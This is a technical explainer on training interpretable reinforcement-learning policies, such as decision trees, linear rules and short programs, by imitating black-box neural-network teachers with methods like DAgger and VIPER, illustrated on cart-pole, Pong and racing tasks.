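# Using a black-box teacher to train an interpretable policy

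## Teachers, students and readable policies

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. The program is often a neural network. Such networks perform well at tasks like playing video games, steering simulated robots and balancing unstable machinery, but nobody can tell how they make decisions by reading them. One remedy is to use the trained network as a teacher. A simpler student, such as a decision tree or a short program, learns to imitate the network, and people then read the student.

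### States, rewards and values

Cart-pole is one of the field's oldest test problems. A controller has to keep a pole upright on a hinge on top of a cart by pushing the cart left or right along a frictionless track. Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, the documentation page for a widely used software version, gives the rules. The *state*, meaning what the controller knows at a given moment, consists of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The two *actions* are push left and push right. Every step earns a *reward* of 1. An *episode*, or single attempt, ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees from vertical, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or 500 steps have passed.

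The *return* is the total reward over an episode, so a perfect controller scores 500. Researchers often discount later rewards, multiplying each by a factor γ slightly below 1 for every step of delay:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one, and a perfect episode is worth about 99.

A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each state. The *Q-value* of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action now and following a given policy afterwards. Suppose the pole leans to the right. A push to the right lets the policy keep it up for 400 more steps, while a push to the left brings it down after 10. Without discounting, the two Q-values are 400 and 10, so the choice matters a great deal. When the pole is almost still and upright, the policy can recover from either push, and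 the two Q-values are nearly equal.

Some networks, such as the deep Q-network (DQN), learn to estimate Q-values and then take the action with the highest estimate. Others, such as those trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), output action probabilities directly and have no Q-values for a student to learn from.

### A black box beside a tree

For cart-pole, *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) used a DQN with four layers and 38,531 parameters. A computer chooses each push by feeding the four state numbers through all those layers. Anyone with the network's file can print every parameter, but people call the network a black box because the printout does not help them understand its choices. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021) attributes this difficulty to the number of parameters, typically thousands to millions,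 and to the complex, non-linear ways in which they interact.

Compare a tree with one test and two leaves, which *CDT* (2020) reports as the decision stage of a policy learned for the same problem:

Is wθ + θ̇ < 0? If yes, push left. If no, push right.

Here θ is the pole's angle (positive to the right), θ̇ is its angular velocity, and w is a fixed weight. If w = 1 and the pole leans slightly right (θ = 0.05) while swinging left (θ̇ = −0.2), the sum is −0.15, so the rule pushes the cart left. This slows the pole's leftward swing. A person can check the whole rule this way in a minute or two, including the cases where it might go wrong.

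That test combines two inputs. More commonly, each test in a tree uses only one, and cart-pole then needs a few more leaves. Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, found near-optimal returns with four leaves. Their tree first tests which way the pole is turning and then which way it leans. If the pole leans left and is turning left, the cart moves left, which accelerates the pole back to the right, and the mirror-image case works the same way. If the pole leans one way and is turning the other, the cart moves toward the side the pole leans to, so the pole keeps moving toward vertical.

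Trees of this sort can also learn from the black box's choices. In *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the DQN played 750 episodes, and its choices became the training labels for trees between 2 and 9 tests deep. The network is the *teacher* and each tree is a *student*. Episodes in that version of cart-pole stop at 200 steps, and the trees that follow a single branch at each test reached that maximum at every depth except 3.

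### Policy classes

The form of a student's policy must be chosen before training. The *policy class* is the set of all policies that this form allows. For cart-pole, one class is the set of trees with two levels of single-input tests, which have three tests and four leaves. Each test compares one of four inputs with a threshold, and each leaf gives one of two actions. There are therefore 64 ways to choose the inputs and 16 ways to label the leaves, not counting the choice of thresholds. No teacher can make the student better than the best policy in its class. For example, a tree with a single one-input test cannot express the rule wθ + θ̇ < 0, however many examples are used to train it.

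*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) lists trees, programs, first-order logic and linear maps as the usual candidates for interpretable policies.

A *linear rule* computes a weighted sum of the inputs for each action and takes the action with the largest sum. Kohler and colleagues write one out in full for mountain car, a problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. With position p and velocity v, the three scores are:

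- push left: 0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575
- no push: −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.63
- push right: −0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054

At p = −0.5 and v = 0.01, the third score is highest, so the car pushes right. At v = −0.01, the first score is highest, so it pushes left. At this point on the slope, the policy pushes in the direction the car is already rolling, which is how the car gains height by rocking back and forth.

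A *decision tree* chooses an action through a sequence of yes-or-no tests. Each test in an ordinary tree compares one input with a threshold, while an *oblique* tree uses a weighted sum of inputs, as the one-test rule above does. A *programmatic policy* is a short program in a restricted language, which may offer arithmetic, conditions and sometimes loops or memory. *Logical rules* choose actions based on objects and their relations, as in "if an enemy is close and to the left, move right". These categories overlap, since any tree is also a program made of nested conditions.

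### What "interpretable" means

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that papers claimed interpretability without defining it and meant different things by it. One of the meanings he distinguished, *simulatability*, fits policies well. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation that leads to the output in reasonable time. Recent work keeps almost the same definition. For example, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

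Lipton noticed that the definition covers two different tasks: following one decision from state to action, and understanding what the whole policy would do in any state. The two take about the same effort for a linear rule, but for a tree the gap grows quickly with depth. A full tree of depth 10 contains 1,023 tests, of which any one decision passes through only 10. Kohler and colleagues therefore measure the two separately, using computation time per decision for the first and the policy's size in bytes for the second.

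Vos and Verwer illustrate the difference with a harder cart-pole task, in which the pole starts out hanging down and the controller must swing it up. They allowed the tree 32 leaves and concede that it may be too large to interpret completely. Single branches are still easy to follow. When the cart is more than 0.912 units to the right, the tree moves it back left, unless the cart is moving right while the pole leans far right and is still turning that way. A nearly mirrored branch covers the left-hand side. A reader can verify both branches and still be unable to grasp the whole middle part of the tree, which handles the balancing.

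No policy class guarantees either kind of reading. Lipton argued that deep trees, long rule lists and linear models with very many inputs could all be less transparent than a compact neural network. He granted that "reasonable time" is subjective but thought the limits of human cognition restrict how much people can disagree about it. The inputs also matter. A test on the brightness of one pixel is easy to carry out but explains almost nothing. Vos and Verwer avoided tasks where each input is a pixel and chose problems whose inputs have a meaning, such as an angle or a speed.

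Simulatability has a second meaning. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), it is the degree to which an *explanation* helps a person or another program predict a model's outputs. The model itself may still be opaque, because the reader studies the explanation instead.

### Surrogates and replacements

Simple copies of black-box policies can be divided in a similar way into *surrogates*, which explain a teacher that stays in use, and *replacements*, which are used instead of the teacher. The distinction is easy to miss because researchers say "distil", "extract" and "imitate" in both cases.

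Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, built surrogates, including a 15-node tree fitted to a cart-pole controller that scored the full 200 points. The tree was used to explain the controller, not to balance the pole. It relied partly on the cart's position, which a good controller should hardly need because the physics is the same everywhere along the track. They thought the likely cause was that the simulation always started from a similar place, which left position and velocity so closely correlated that the controller could use either one. The tree also treated left and right differently, probably because the pole usually began by falling left. Both findings suggest that the controller might fail from a new starting position.

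For this to work, the surrogate needs high *fidelity*, meaning it must choose the same action as the original in nearly all states. Otherwise, a flaw that a reader finds may exist only in the surrogate. Bastani and colleagues checked this by also testing the controller on the cart-pole questions from their user study, and the answers matched. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) fit a tree to an agent's behaviour, pick out the branch that applies in the current state, and give that branch to a language model, which writes an explanation in ordinary English. The original policy continues to choose the agent's actions.

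A student that replaces its teacher is judged by its own return. The reader need not worry about its fidelity, because the policy they read is the one that acts. It also gains nothing by copying the teacher's mistakes, which a surrogate must reproduce to be useful. Fidelity and return usually improve together, but not always. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2020), in *Modelling Agent Policies with Interpretable Imitation Learning*, fitted trees to two hand-written driving controllers in a traffic simulator, mainly to understand the controllers, and then let the trees drive. Trees that copied the controllers more accurately generally drove more safely. However, mid-sized trees seemed to crash or stall less often than the largest ones. Bewley et al. suggest this may be because fewer leaves meant fewer changes of acceleration.

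VIPER, a 2018 method for extracting decision trees from Q-networks, made it practical to replace the network with a tree in several small control problems. Replacement is the more demanding aim because anyone who removes the network has to know how much return is lost with the simple policy, and whether that policy works on its own in states the network used to handle.

### Where the idea came from

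Rule extraction came first. In the 1990s several groups tried to turn trained neural networks into readable rules, mostly for classification, where a model sorts cases into categories. Many of their methods depended on a particular network design. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* removed that requirement with an algorithm called TREPAN, which needs only the network's outputs for the cases it is given. An ordinary tree learner has fewer examples for each successive test, because every test divides the data, and the lowest tests are based on only a handful. TREPAN generates new cases that satisfy all the tests so far and has the network label them, so that it considers at least 1,000 cases before choosing each test. On a heart-disease data set, the network classified 84.5% of test cases correctly, TREPAN's tree 81.8%, and a tree that the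 standard program C4.5 learned from the data alone 71.0%. The network was a better teacher than the raw data, since the extracted trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four data sets, although on one of them the difference was not statistically significant.

Model compression, which Bucila and colleagues introduced in 2006, used the same method for a new purpose, to make models small and fast. They trained a small neural network to mimic a large *ensemble*, a group of models whose predictions are combined. Ba and Caruana report in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* that the small network was often as accurate as the ensemble with a thousandth of the parameters. In their own speech-recognition experiment, a network with one hidden layer of 8,000 units had an error rate of 23.1% when it learned from the original labels and 21.6% when it learned from an ensemble of nine deeper networks.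 They offer several reasons for the improvement, including that a teacher can filter out wrong labels and that its graded scores carry more information than the correct answer alone.

*Policy Distillation* (Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2015) brought distillation, the fitting of a student to a trained model's outputs, to reinforcement learning. DQN teachers played Atari video games, and student networks learned from the recorded screens and Q-values. Over ten games, students with a fifteenth of the parameters matched their teachers on average, and students a quarter of the size did better than their teachers. Small DQNs that learn the games from scratch do considerably worse. Rusu and colleagues suspect that a network needs the extra capacity to find a good policy but can lose most of it afterwards. If that also holds for trees and programs, it is the best argument for using a teacher.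 The paper does not test this on readable students, since even its smallest network had 62,000 parameters and could not be read.

When the student must be readable and run without the teacher, the teacher's role in training has three stages. In *seeding*, the student starts by fitting the teacher's recorded behaviour. During *guidance*, the student improves by collecting reward or searching through its policy class, while the teacher continues to label states, estimate values or pull the student back toward the teacher's choices. At *removal*, this influence ends and the student must obtain its return without it.

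## Copying the teacher's actions and using its value estimates

The simplest way to seed a student is *behaviour cloning*. The teacher plays some episodes while a program records each state and the teacher's action. An ordinary learning algorithm then fits the student to those pairs, without needing the teacher again. The cart-pole trees that learned from 750 recorded episodes were trained this way.

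### How small errors compound

When a policy takes a wrong action, it changes the state it has to deal with next, whereas an ordinary classifier's mistake doesn't affect its next input. After one mistake, the student may be in a situation the teacher never got into. The recording of the teacher then contains nothing relevant, so a second mistake becomes more likely.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, start from a bound on this damage that two of them had proved earlier. Suppose the student disagrees with the teacher in a fraction ε of the states the teacher visits, an episode lasts T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Let J be the expected total cost of an episode, so that lower is better. Then

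J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + T²ε

The bound grows with the square of T because the student might make its first mistake at any of T steps, and up to T steps might go wrong after it. In some problems the loss does grow this fast, so tightening the bound requires assuming more about the task.

In a hypothetical 500-step cart-pole task, any wrong push brings the pole down. A student that agrees with the teacher in 99.9% of the teacher's states survives the whole episode only about 61% of the time and loses 107 steps on average. The bound allows a loss of 250 steps. If the student could recover immediately from every mistake, it would lose half a step on average.

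A longer recording does not necessarily help. Ross and colleagues trained a linear controller to steer a kart in a racing game from a shrunken image of the screen, with a human player as the teacher. Extra laps from the human did not reduce the number of times the kart fell off the track, because the laps were much alike and did not show how to recover from a mistake. In a Super Mario game, the teacher was a planning program that could simulate the consequences of each move. It always jumped well before reaching an obstacle. The clone sometimes ended up right against one, had no example of what to do there, and often stayed stuck.

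### DAgger: labelling the states the student reaches

The remedy in the same paper is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The student acts, and the teacher supplies the correct action for the states the student gets into. The algorithm goes as follows:

1. Start with an empty data set and any student from the policy class.
2. Run a mixture of teacher and student for some episodes. At each step, the mixture takes the teacher's action with probability β and the student's action otherwise.
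3. Ask the teacher what it would do in every state that came up, whoever chose the action there.
4. Add these states and answers to the data set, and keep everything from earlier rounds.
5. Fit a new student to the whole data set, lower β, and return to step 2.
6. After N rounds, keep the student that does best in validation, which need not be the last one.

Usually β is 1 in the first round, so that round is plain behaviour cloning. In the simplest version, β then drops straight to 0. A slower decline can be slightly better. In the Mario game, where a full stage is about 4,250 units long, Mario travelled 3,030 units per stage on average when β was halved every round, and 2,980 when it dropped straight to 0. Ross and colleagues suspect that the early students filled the data set with scenes of Mario stuck in one place, and that an occasional action from the teacher freed him to reach new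 situations. Lowering β by only a tenth each round made learning much slower.

Because of step 3, DAgger needs a teacher that can supply actions during training. The states depend on the student's mistakes, so a recording made beforehand can't contain the right actions for them. Supplying them during training is awkward for a human, who has to say how they would steer while the kart goes somewhere else. A trained neural network is a convenient teacher because it needs only one forward pass per state. It outputs an action for any state, but the action isn't guaranteed to be good in states far from those it was trained on. DAgger also needs a simulator, or some other place where a bad early student can fail harmlessly.

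In the kart game, each round added one lap of data, or about 1,000 examples. The student almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never fell off after 15. With an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which ends with a random mixture of students, the kart still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

DAgger comes with a better guarantee than cloning:

J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + uTε + O(1)

The last term stays bounded as episodes get longer. The error rate ε is now the lowest that any single policy in the class achieves across all the states the students themselves reached in training. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards.

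The term uTε comes from switching control of an episode from the teacher to the student one step at a time. After t switches, the student controls the first t steps and the teacher controls the rest. Each switch changes the cost only if the two disagree at that step, and then by at most u, so it adds at most uε on average. Switching all T steps therefore adds at most uTε. With T = 500, ε = 0.001 and u = 5, the student loses at most 2.5 steps, apart from the O(1) term.

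This is a large improvement when u is small, which happens when the teacher can recover from a mistake within a few steps. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the episode, u is about as large as T, and the bound is again proportional to T². The error rate ε also stays high if no policy in the student's class can reproduce the teacher's choices, however many rounds the algorithm runs.

### Q-DAgger: counting what each mistake costs

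DAgger counts every disagreement with the teacher equally. This hardly matters for a large student, which can match the teacher in nearly every state. But a tree with a few leaves has to disagree with the teacher in some states, and its return depends on which ones.

Many teachers can supply more than an action. A DQN, for example, also estimates the Q-value of every action it rejects. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduce Q-DAgger, which uses these estimates to measure how bad each disagreement between the student and the teacher is. VIPER adapts Q-DAgger to decision trees. They wanted trees mainly because software can prove properties of a tree far more easily than of a network.

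Let V(s) be the return expected from state s if the teacher stays in control, and let π(s) be the action the student π takes there. The loss in that state is

ℓ(s, π) = V(s) − Q(s, π(s))

This loss is how much the return drops if the student takes one action and the teacher then takes over. It is zero wherever the student copies the teacher. Its average over the states the student visits, multiplied by T, exactly equals J(student) − J(teacher), where J is now the negative of the return. A student with a low average loss therefore has a high return, which is not always true of a student with a low error rate.

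Bastani and colleagues construct a case where the two measures rank two students differently. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor. The teacher walks to the left-hand end and steps down to collect a reward of T. A student that always goes left copies every move except the step down, and earns nothing. A student that always goes right disagrees with the teacher in a large share of its states, but collects a reward of T − α at the right-hand end, where α is less than 1. With T = 30 and α = 0.5, the second student earns 29.5, but the first has the lower error rate under DAgger.

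Minimising ℓ directly is difficult, and standard classifiers expect labels that are simply right or wrong. Q-DAgger therefore keeps the right-or-wrong labels and gives each state a weight:

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

The minimum is over all actions a, so the weight is the return lost by taking the worst action in that state. Suppose a state has two actions with Q-values of 10 and 9.9. The teacher takes the better one, so V is 10 and the weight is 0.1. In another state the Q-values are 10 and 0, so the weight is 10 and a mistake counts 100 times as much. States like this, where a wrong action loses much of the remaining return, are called *critical states*.

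### VIPER: fitting a tree to the weighted states

VIPER follows DAgger's loop, with the teacher acting in the first round and the student in all later ones. Before each fit, it draws a new training set from the accumulated data, choosing each example with a probability proportional to its weight. In the example above, the state with weight 10 is drawn 100 times as often as the state with weight 0.1. If the data contain 1,000 states like the harmless one and 10 like the critical one, the critical states make up 1% of the original data and about half of the new set.

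VIPER then runs CART, a standard tree-learning program, on the resampled set. CART builds a tree from the top down, choosing at each point the test that best separates examples with different actions. Because the set contains many copies of the critical states, CART uses its limited number of tests mostly to choose the right actions in those states. Resampling has the same effect on average as changing CART's objective, without modifying the program. After the last round, VIPER keeps the tree with the best validation result.

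For Q-DAgger, Bastani and colleagues prove that with high probability, after enough rounds, one of the students satisfies

J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + Tε + Õ(1)

The Õ(1) term hides constants and logarithmic factors. The new bound drops the factor u from DAgger's bound, but ε is now the average *weighted* error, which weights each mistake by the reward lost in the state where it happens instead of the most that could be lost in any state. Suppose an episode has 500 steps, a mistake loses 400 units of reward in a few critical states and 1 everywhere else, and the student is wrong in 2% of states, none of them critical. DAgger's bound on the lost reward is 400 × 500 × 0.02 = 4,000, which is useless when the total reward for the episode is 500. The new bound is 500 × 0.02 × 1 = 10. If the student's mistakes are in the critical states instead, the new bound is no better than the old one.

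The theorem does not strictly cover VIPER, because the proof requires a learner with a convex loss (roughly, one with no false minima where training could get stuck), and tree learning does not meet this condition. Bastani and colleagues describe their use of CART as a heuristic.

The weight is also a crude measure when there are more than two actions. Suppose the Q-values in a state are 10, 9.9 and 0. The weight is 10, so VIPER penalises the nearly optimal second action as heavily as the far worse third one. *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2021) criticises VIPER for only separating right actions from wrong ones, when it could use the Q-values to rank them all.

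For teachers without Q-values, such as PPO networks, Bastani and colleagues instead use the logarithm of the probability the teacher gives to each action. The logarithms for two actions differ by about 4.6 if their probabilities are 99% and 1%, and by zero if their probabilities are equal. This substitution is justified if the teacher picks actions with probabilities proportional to e^Q. Ordinary training does not enforce that, so a network may give one action a probability near 100% in a state where the choice hardly matters.

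### What VIPER achieved

One test of VIPER used the Atari game Pong, in which the first player to score 21 points wins. The teacher was a DQN that played from screen images and won every game 21–0. A small tree could not have read images, so the student received seven numbers extracted from the screen, describing the ball and the paddle. So a student can use simpler inputs than its teacher, as long as both inputs describe the same moment of the game. After 80 rounds of 10 games each, VIPER's tree also won every game 21–0.

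That tree had 769 nodes, counting both tests and leaves. DAgger without the weights needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. For a winning margin of 20 points, the trees had 127 nodes with the weights and 3,459 without them, and for an even score they had 31 and 127. These comparisons are good evidence that the weights allow smaller trees, since both methods used the same teacher and tree learner.

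The other results were:

- **Cart-pole.** A tree with three nodes, one test and two leaves, kept the pole up for all 200 steps while moving the cart to the right.
- **A simplified Pong**, with a wall in place of the opponent. A tree with 31 nodes lasted the full 250 steps in every test game.
- **Half-cheetah**, a simulated two-legged runner. The tree scored 4,014 and its PPO teacher 4,189, but the tree had 9,757 nodes, far too many for anyone to read as a whole.

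Bastani and colleagues also compared VIPER with fitted Q-iteration, an older method that learns a tree policy from reward without a pretrained teacher. On cart-pole, fitted Q-iteration reached a reward of only 104.3 out of a possible 200 after 200,000 episodes. VIPER reached 200 within a few thousand episodes, including those used to train the teacher. This shows that a teacher can greatly reduce the number of episodes needed, but only relative to this one older method.

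### Does the weighting help in general?

Later tests have been less favourable. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, compared VIPER with a plain DAgger-style method at two tree depths. The tasks included acrobot, where a two-part arm has to swing itself up, lunar lander, where a spacecraft has to touch down gently, and small grid rooms that an agent has to cross. These are the average returns, where higher is better:

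| Task | DAgger-style, depth 5 | VIPER, depth 5 | DAgger-style, depth 8 | VIPER, depth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole (maximum 500) | 446 | 457 | 476 | 480 |
| Acrobot | −97 | −77 | −75 | −75 |
| Lunar lander | −197 | −200 | −150 | −169 |
| Empty room, random start | 0.583 | 0.651 | 0.845 | 0.845 |
| Room with a wall of lava | 0.458 | 0.456 | 0.799 | 0.801 |

VIPER is clearly ahead only on acrobot and in the empty room, both at depth 5. Each figure is an average over 25 episodes, so several of the smaller differences are probably noise. Marton and colleagues conclude that the two methods perform about equally well for small, readable trees.

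They also explain why their VIPER trees fell short of the perfect cart-pole scores that the original trees achieved. The 2018 experiments used an older version of the task that stops after 200 steps and has less randomness. A controller that lets the cart drift slowly toward the edge can get a perfect score over 200 steps and still fail before step 500, so a three-node tree's perfect score on the older version is less remarkable than it sounds.

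Tree size alone does not explain why the weights mattered so much in Pong and so little here. A tree of depth 5 can have 63 nodes, and in Pong VIPER was already well ahead of DAgger with 31 nodes. Part of the explanation may be that Marton and colleagues trained their teachers with PPO, so the weights may have been less accurate than those from the DQN in Pong. The tasks also differ, since in Pong most of the paddle's movements are irrelevant while the ball is travelling away, and a few moments decide each point. Weights should help most when the choice of action matters much more in some states than in others.

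### Forty thousand students

In 2025, Kohler and colleagues made the broadest comparison. They wrote behaviour cloning, DAgger and Q-DAgger as one algorithm with two settings, the number of rounds and whether the weights are used. One round gives behaviour cloning, several rounds give DAgger, and adding the weights gives Q-DAgger. They used it to train about 40,000 students, including linear rules, ordinary and oblique trees, and very small neural networks. Roughly 35,000 of these learned classic control problems such as cart-pole and mountain car, 5,000 learned to control robots in the MuJoCo simulator, and 400 learned Atari games from lists of objects on the screen. They mainly wanted to measure readability, but the returns are also informative.

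DAgger did better than cloning on both the control problems and the robots. Each method had the same total number of examples, either 50,000 or 100,000. Cloning took all its examples from the teacher's episodes, while DAgger collected its examples over several rounds, mostly from the student's episodes. DAgger's advantage therefore comes from where its examples were collected rather than their number. Kohler and colleagues did not run cloning on Atari.

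Q-DAgger did best on the Atari games, which is consistent with VIPER's success in Pong. Both Q-DAgger and DAgger learned from DQN teachers on these games, so the comparison isolates the effect of the weights, although it involves only 400 students and four games. The comparison on the control problems isolates that effect less well, because DAgger's teachers included both PPO and DQN networks, while Q-DAgger's were all DQNs. Kohler and colleagues could not use Q-DAgger for the robots, because a robot's action is a set of continuous forces and their teachers did not choose from a finite list of actions over which to take the minimum.

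Students nearly always matched their teachers on the classic control problems. On the robots and the Atari games, the average student fell well short, even with the best imitation method. That average includes some extremely small students, such as trees with four nodes, so it is a poor guide to what the best ones can do. The best students solved Pong and half-cheetah, where the state consists of about 20 numbers. (Pong counted as solved at 14 points, a lower standard than VIPER's 21.) No student solved Seaquest, a submarine game with 180 numbers in its state. Trees tended to do best on Atari, and the small neural networks on classic control.

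### Working from a fixed recording

DAgger and VIPER need to query the teacher and run a simulator throughout training. Sometimes neither is available, and the only data is a recording of the teacher's episodes, perhaps with its Q-values. Several later methods try to learn more from such a recording than cloning does.

Most of them use the *advantage* of an action, defined as A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). This is VIPER's loss ℓ with the sign reversed. The advantage is zero for the teacher's action if the teacher always takes the same one in that state, and negative for any worse action.

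Li and colleagues, who criticised VIPER's weights, built the advantage into the tree learner itself, in a method called Dpic. CART chooses the test that best separates the teacher's actions, whereas Dpic chooses the test that lets each branch take a single action with little lost advantage. In the state with Q-values of 10, 9.9 and 0, the loss is 0.1 for the second action and 10 for the third. A naive version would compare tests only by the loss that remains after the split. If "push left" has the smallest loss of any single action for a group of states, and also for both halves of the group under every possible test, no test reduces the loss and the learner picks one arbitrarily. Dpic avoids this by scoring each test with an entropy measure, which still reflects how far the test separates states with different losses.

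A more fundamental problem is that the recording covers the states the teacher visited, while the student's return depends on the states the student visits. The sum of advantages over the recording is a good estimate of the student's return only if the student visits similar states to the teacher, and a small tree usually cannot. On a 200-step cart-pole task, trees with at most three nodes scored 17.8 when they learned from advantages alone and 175.7 when they cloned the teacher. With 31 nodes, learning from advantages alone did better, scoring 199.2 against 190.0 for cloning. Li and colleagues therefore add a fixed penalty for every disagreement with the teacher, which brings the three-node trees back to 175.7. They report the highest return in 15 of 18 combinations of task and tree size, but this count is somewhat generous because it takes the best of several versions of their method and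 they chose the size of the penalty by looking at the returns.

They also show that VIPER relies heavily on letting the student act. On Pong, with trees limited to a size of 80, standard VIPER scored 21.0. When only the teacher collected data, the score fell to −7.6, even though VIPER still used the weights. Dpic combined with this offline version of VIPER did about as well as standard VIPER, and it visited states much more like the teacher's. This is an advantage for a surrogate, since a tree that learned from the student's mistakes may use some of its tests on situations the teacher never encounters.

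Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, apply a similar idea to linear students. Their method, EXPLAIN, records the teacher's Q-values for all actions once and then adjusts the student's weights to increase

(expected advantage of the student's actions) − η × (squared difference between the two policies' action probabilities)

The number η is a teacher weight: it sets how strongly agreement counts beside value. The formula comes from a lower bound on the student's return, which guarantees

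J(student) − J(teacher) ≥ (expected advantage) − γ/(2(1 − γ)³) × (largest difference between the policies)²

Here J is the return, so higher is better. With γ = 0.99, the factor in front of the squared difference is 495,000, but the return cannot exceed 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1. The bound is therefore uninformative once the two policies differ by more than about 0.014 in any state. It explains why the objective has two parts, but it does not help in choosing η, which Dispoto and colleagues set to 0.01 or 0.001 in the experiments.

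EXPLAIN was most useful on an inverted pendulum, a task similar to cart-pole, with the force divided into 100 numbered actions. Dispoto and colleagues passed the action number through a sine function, so that several numbers produce the same force. A clone is trained to reproduce the teacher's arbitrary choice among these actions, whereas their advantages show that they are equivalent. With 3, 5 or 10 recorded episodes, the student that used advantages had a higher average return than the clone and varied less between runs. The task was designed to contain this redundancy, so the result is a best case for the method. On mountain car, where small errors do little harm, cloning was enough.

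They also tried a trading task in which the teacher was a large ensemble of trees. The linear student's weights amounted to a simple rule: buy when the volume of the best offers to buy exceeds that of the best offers to sell, and sell when it is lower. The rule was profitable in a simulation with no transaction costs.

Some teachers with continuous actions have a *critic*, a network that estimates Q-values, alongside the network that chooses actions. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) uses the critic to find where the student needs more rules. The student is a set of linear rules, each attached to a point in the state space, and the rule with the nearest point applies. Training begins with one rule, fitted to all the recorded actions. The critic then evaluates the action the student would take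 in each recorded state. The algorithm collects the lowest-scoring states that lie far enough from existing points, clusters them, adds a new point and rule at the centre of each cluster, and refits all the rules.

This avoids the obstacle that prevented Q-DAgger from being used on the robots, because the critic has to score only one action per state and doesn't need to find the worst action. Deproost and colleagues report that a moderate number of rules comes close to the original policy on several benchmarks. However, the procedure ranks states by Q(s, π(s)) rather than by the difference between this and V(s). A state in which even the teacher is about to fail has a low score whatever the student does, so the algorithm may add rules where no rule could help.

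### Adding noise to the teacher's episodes

Adding random noise to the teacher's actions while it plays can also make a recording more useful. The teacher gets into trouble more often, and the recording shows how it recovers. This supplies some of the recoveries missing from the kart laps without running the student. The drawback compared with DAgger is that the noise causes random mistakes near the teacher's usual route, while a small tree makes systematic ones and may drift in a direction the noise rarely pushes the teacher.

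Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, tried this on an inverted pendulum with continuous forces. They added noise to the actions of a network with two layers of 256 units, recorded its responses, and fitted a tree of depth 7 to them. The tree balanced the pole for the full 1,000 steps in all 50 test episodes, but less smoothly than the network. It switched rapidly between pushes in opposite directions, which would wear out a real motor.

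It is hard to tell how much the noise contributed, because Al-Tamari and Kadour report no tree trained without it. They also gave the tree an extra input, the pole's angle plus a multiple of its angular velocity, which may account for much of the success. The same combination makes a one-test controller possible in cart-pole. The work was a master's seminar project on a single easy task, and its measurements are not fully consistent. Al-Tamari and Kadour say the pole swings between about −0.5 and 0.5 radians, but also that an episode ends when it tilts more than 0.21 radians.

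## Guiding the search for programs and logical rules

CART can fit a decision tree quickly because it chooses and scores one test at a time. The parts of a program are harder to judge separately. In "if A and B, then brake", condition A may look useless until B is right. There are also far more candidates. If a program has 15 symbols and each can take 10 values, there are 10¹⁵ programs, and testing each on a one-minute lap of a racing game would take almost two billion years.

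Reward is a poor guide for searching so many programs. A slight change to one weight in a neural network changes the output slightly, so training can calculate which small changes would raise the return. A program's constants can also change gradually, but there is no intermediate step between "and" and "or", so the return has no gradient to follow from one program structure to another. A partly correct program may also earn no extra reward. For example, a steering program that takes left-hand bends perfectly but turns the wrong way on right-hand ones will crash at the first right-hand bend, and may score no better than a program that ignores the road.

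With a teacher, the search scores each candidate by running it on recorded inputs and measuring how far its actions are from the teacher's. The half-correct steering program now scores better than the useless one because it matches the teacher on every left-hand bend. The comparison also requires few resources, since no car has to drive.

### Neurally directed program search

*Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) applies this idea to writing controllers for TORCS, a car-racing simulator. The teacher is a neural network that reads 29 sensors and sets the steering and acceleration. The method, neurally directed program search, looks for a short program that does the same job.

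The programs are written in a small language with constants, arithmetic, conditions, and operations that read or add up recent sensor values. Verma and colleagues restrict it further with a *sketch*, a hand-written grammar of allowed programs. Their sketch allows only PID controllers and conditions for switching between them. A PID controller, a standard tool in control engineering, steers a sensor reading toward a target by adding three terms: one proportional to the current error, one to the sum of recent errors, and one to the latest change in the reading. The search has to find the conditions, sensors and constants.

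The acceleration program it found can be written in two lines:

- target = 0.44 if the car is within 0.001 of the centre of the track, and 0.40 otherwise
- acceleration = 3.97 × (target − rpm) + 0.01 × (sum of the last five errors) + 48.79 × (previous rpm − latest rpm)

Here "rpm" is the scaled engine speed. If it holds steady at 0.42, the output is about 0.08 in the centre of the track, which makes the car speed up, and −0.08 elsewhere, which makes it ease off. The program uses only two of the 29 sensors.

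The search proceeds as follows:

1. The teacher drives one lap while the algorithm records the sensor readings and the teacher's actions.
2. The algorithm lists program templates, which have blanks in place of constants, and chooses constants that bring each template's actions as close as possible to the teacher's. The closest programs then drive, and the one with the highest reward becomes the current program.
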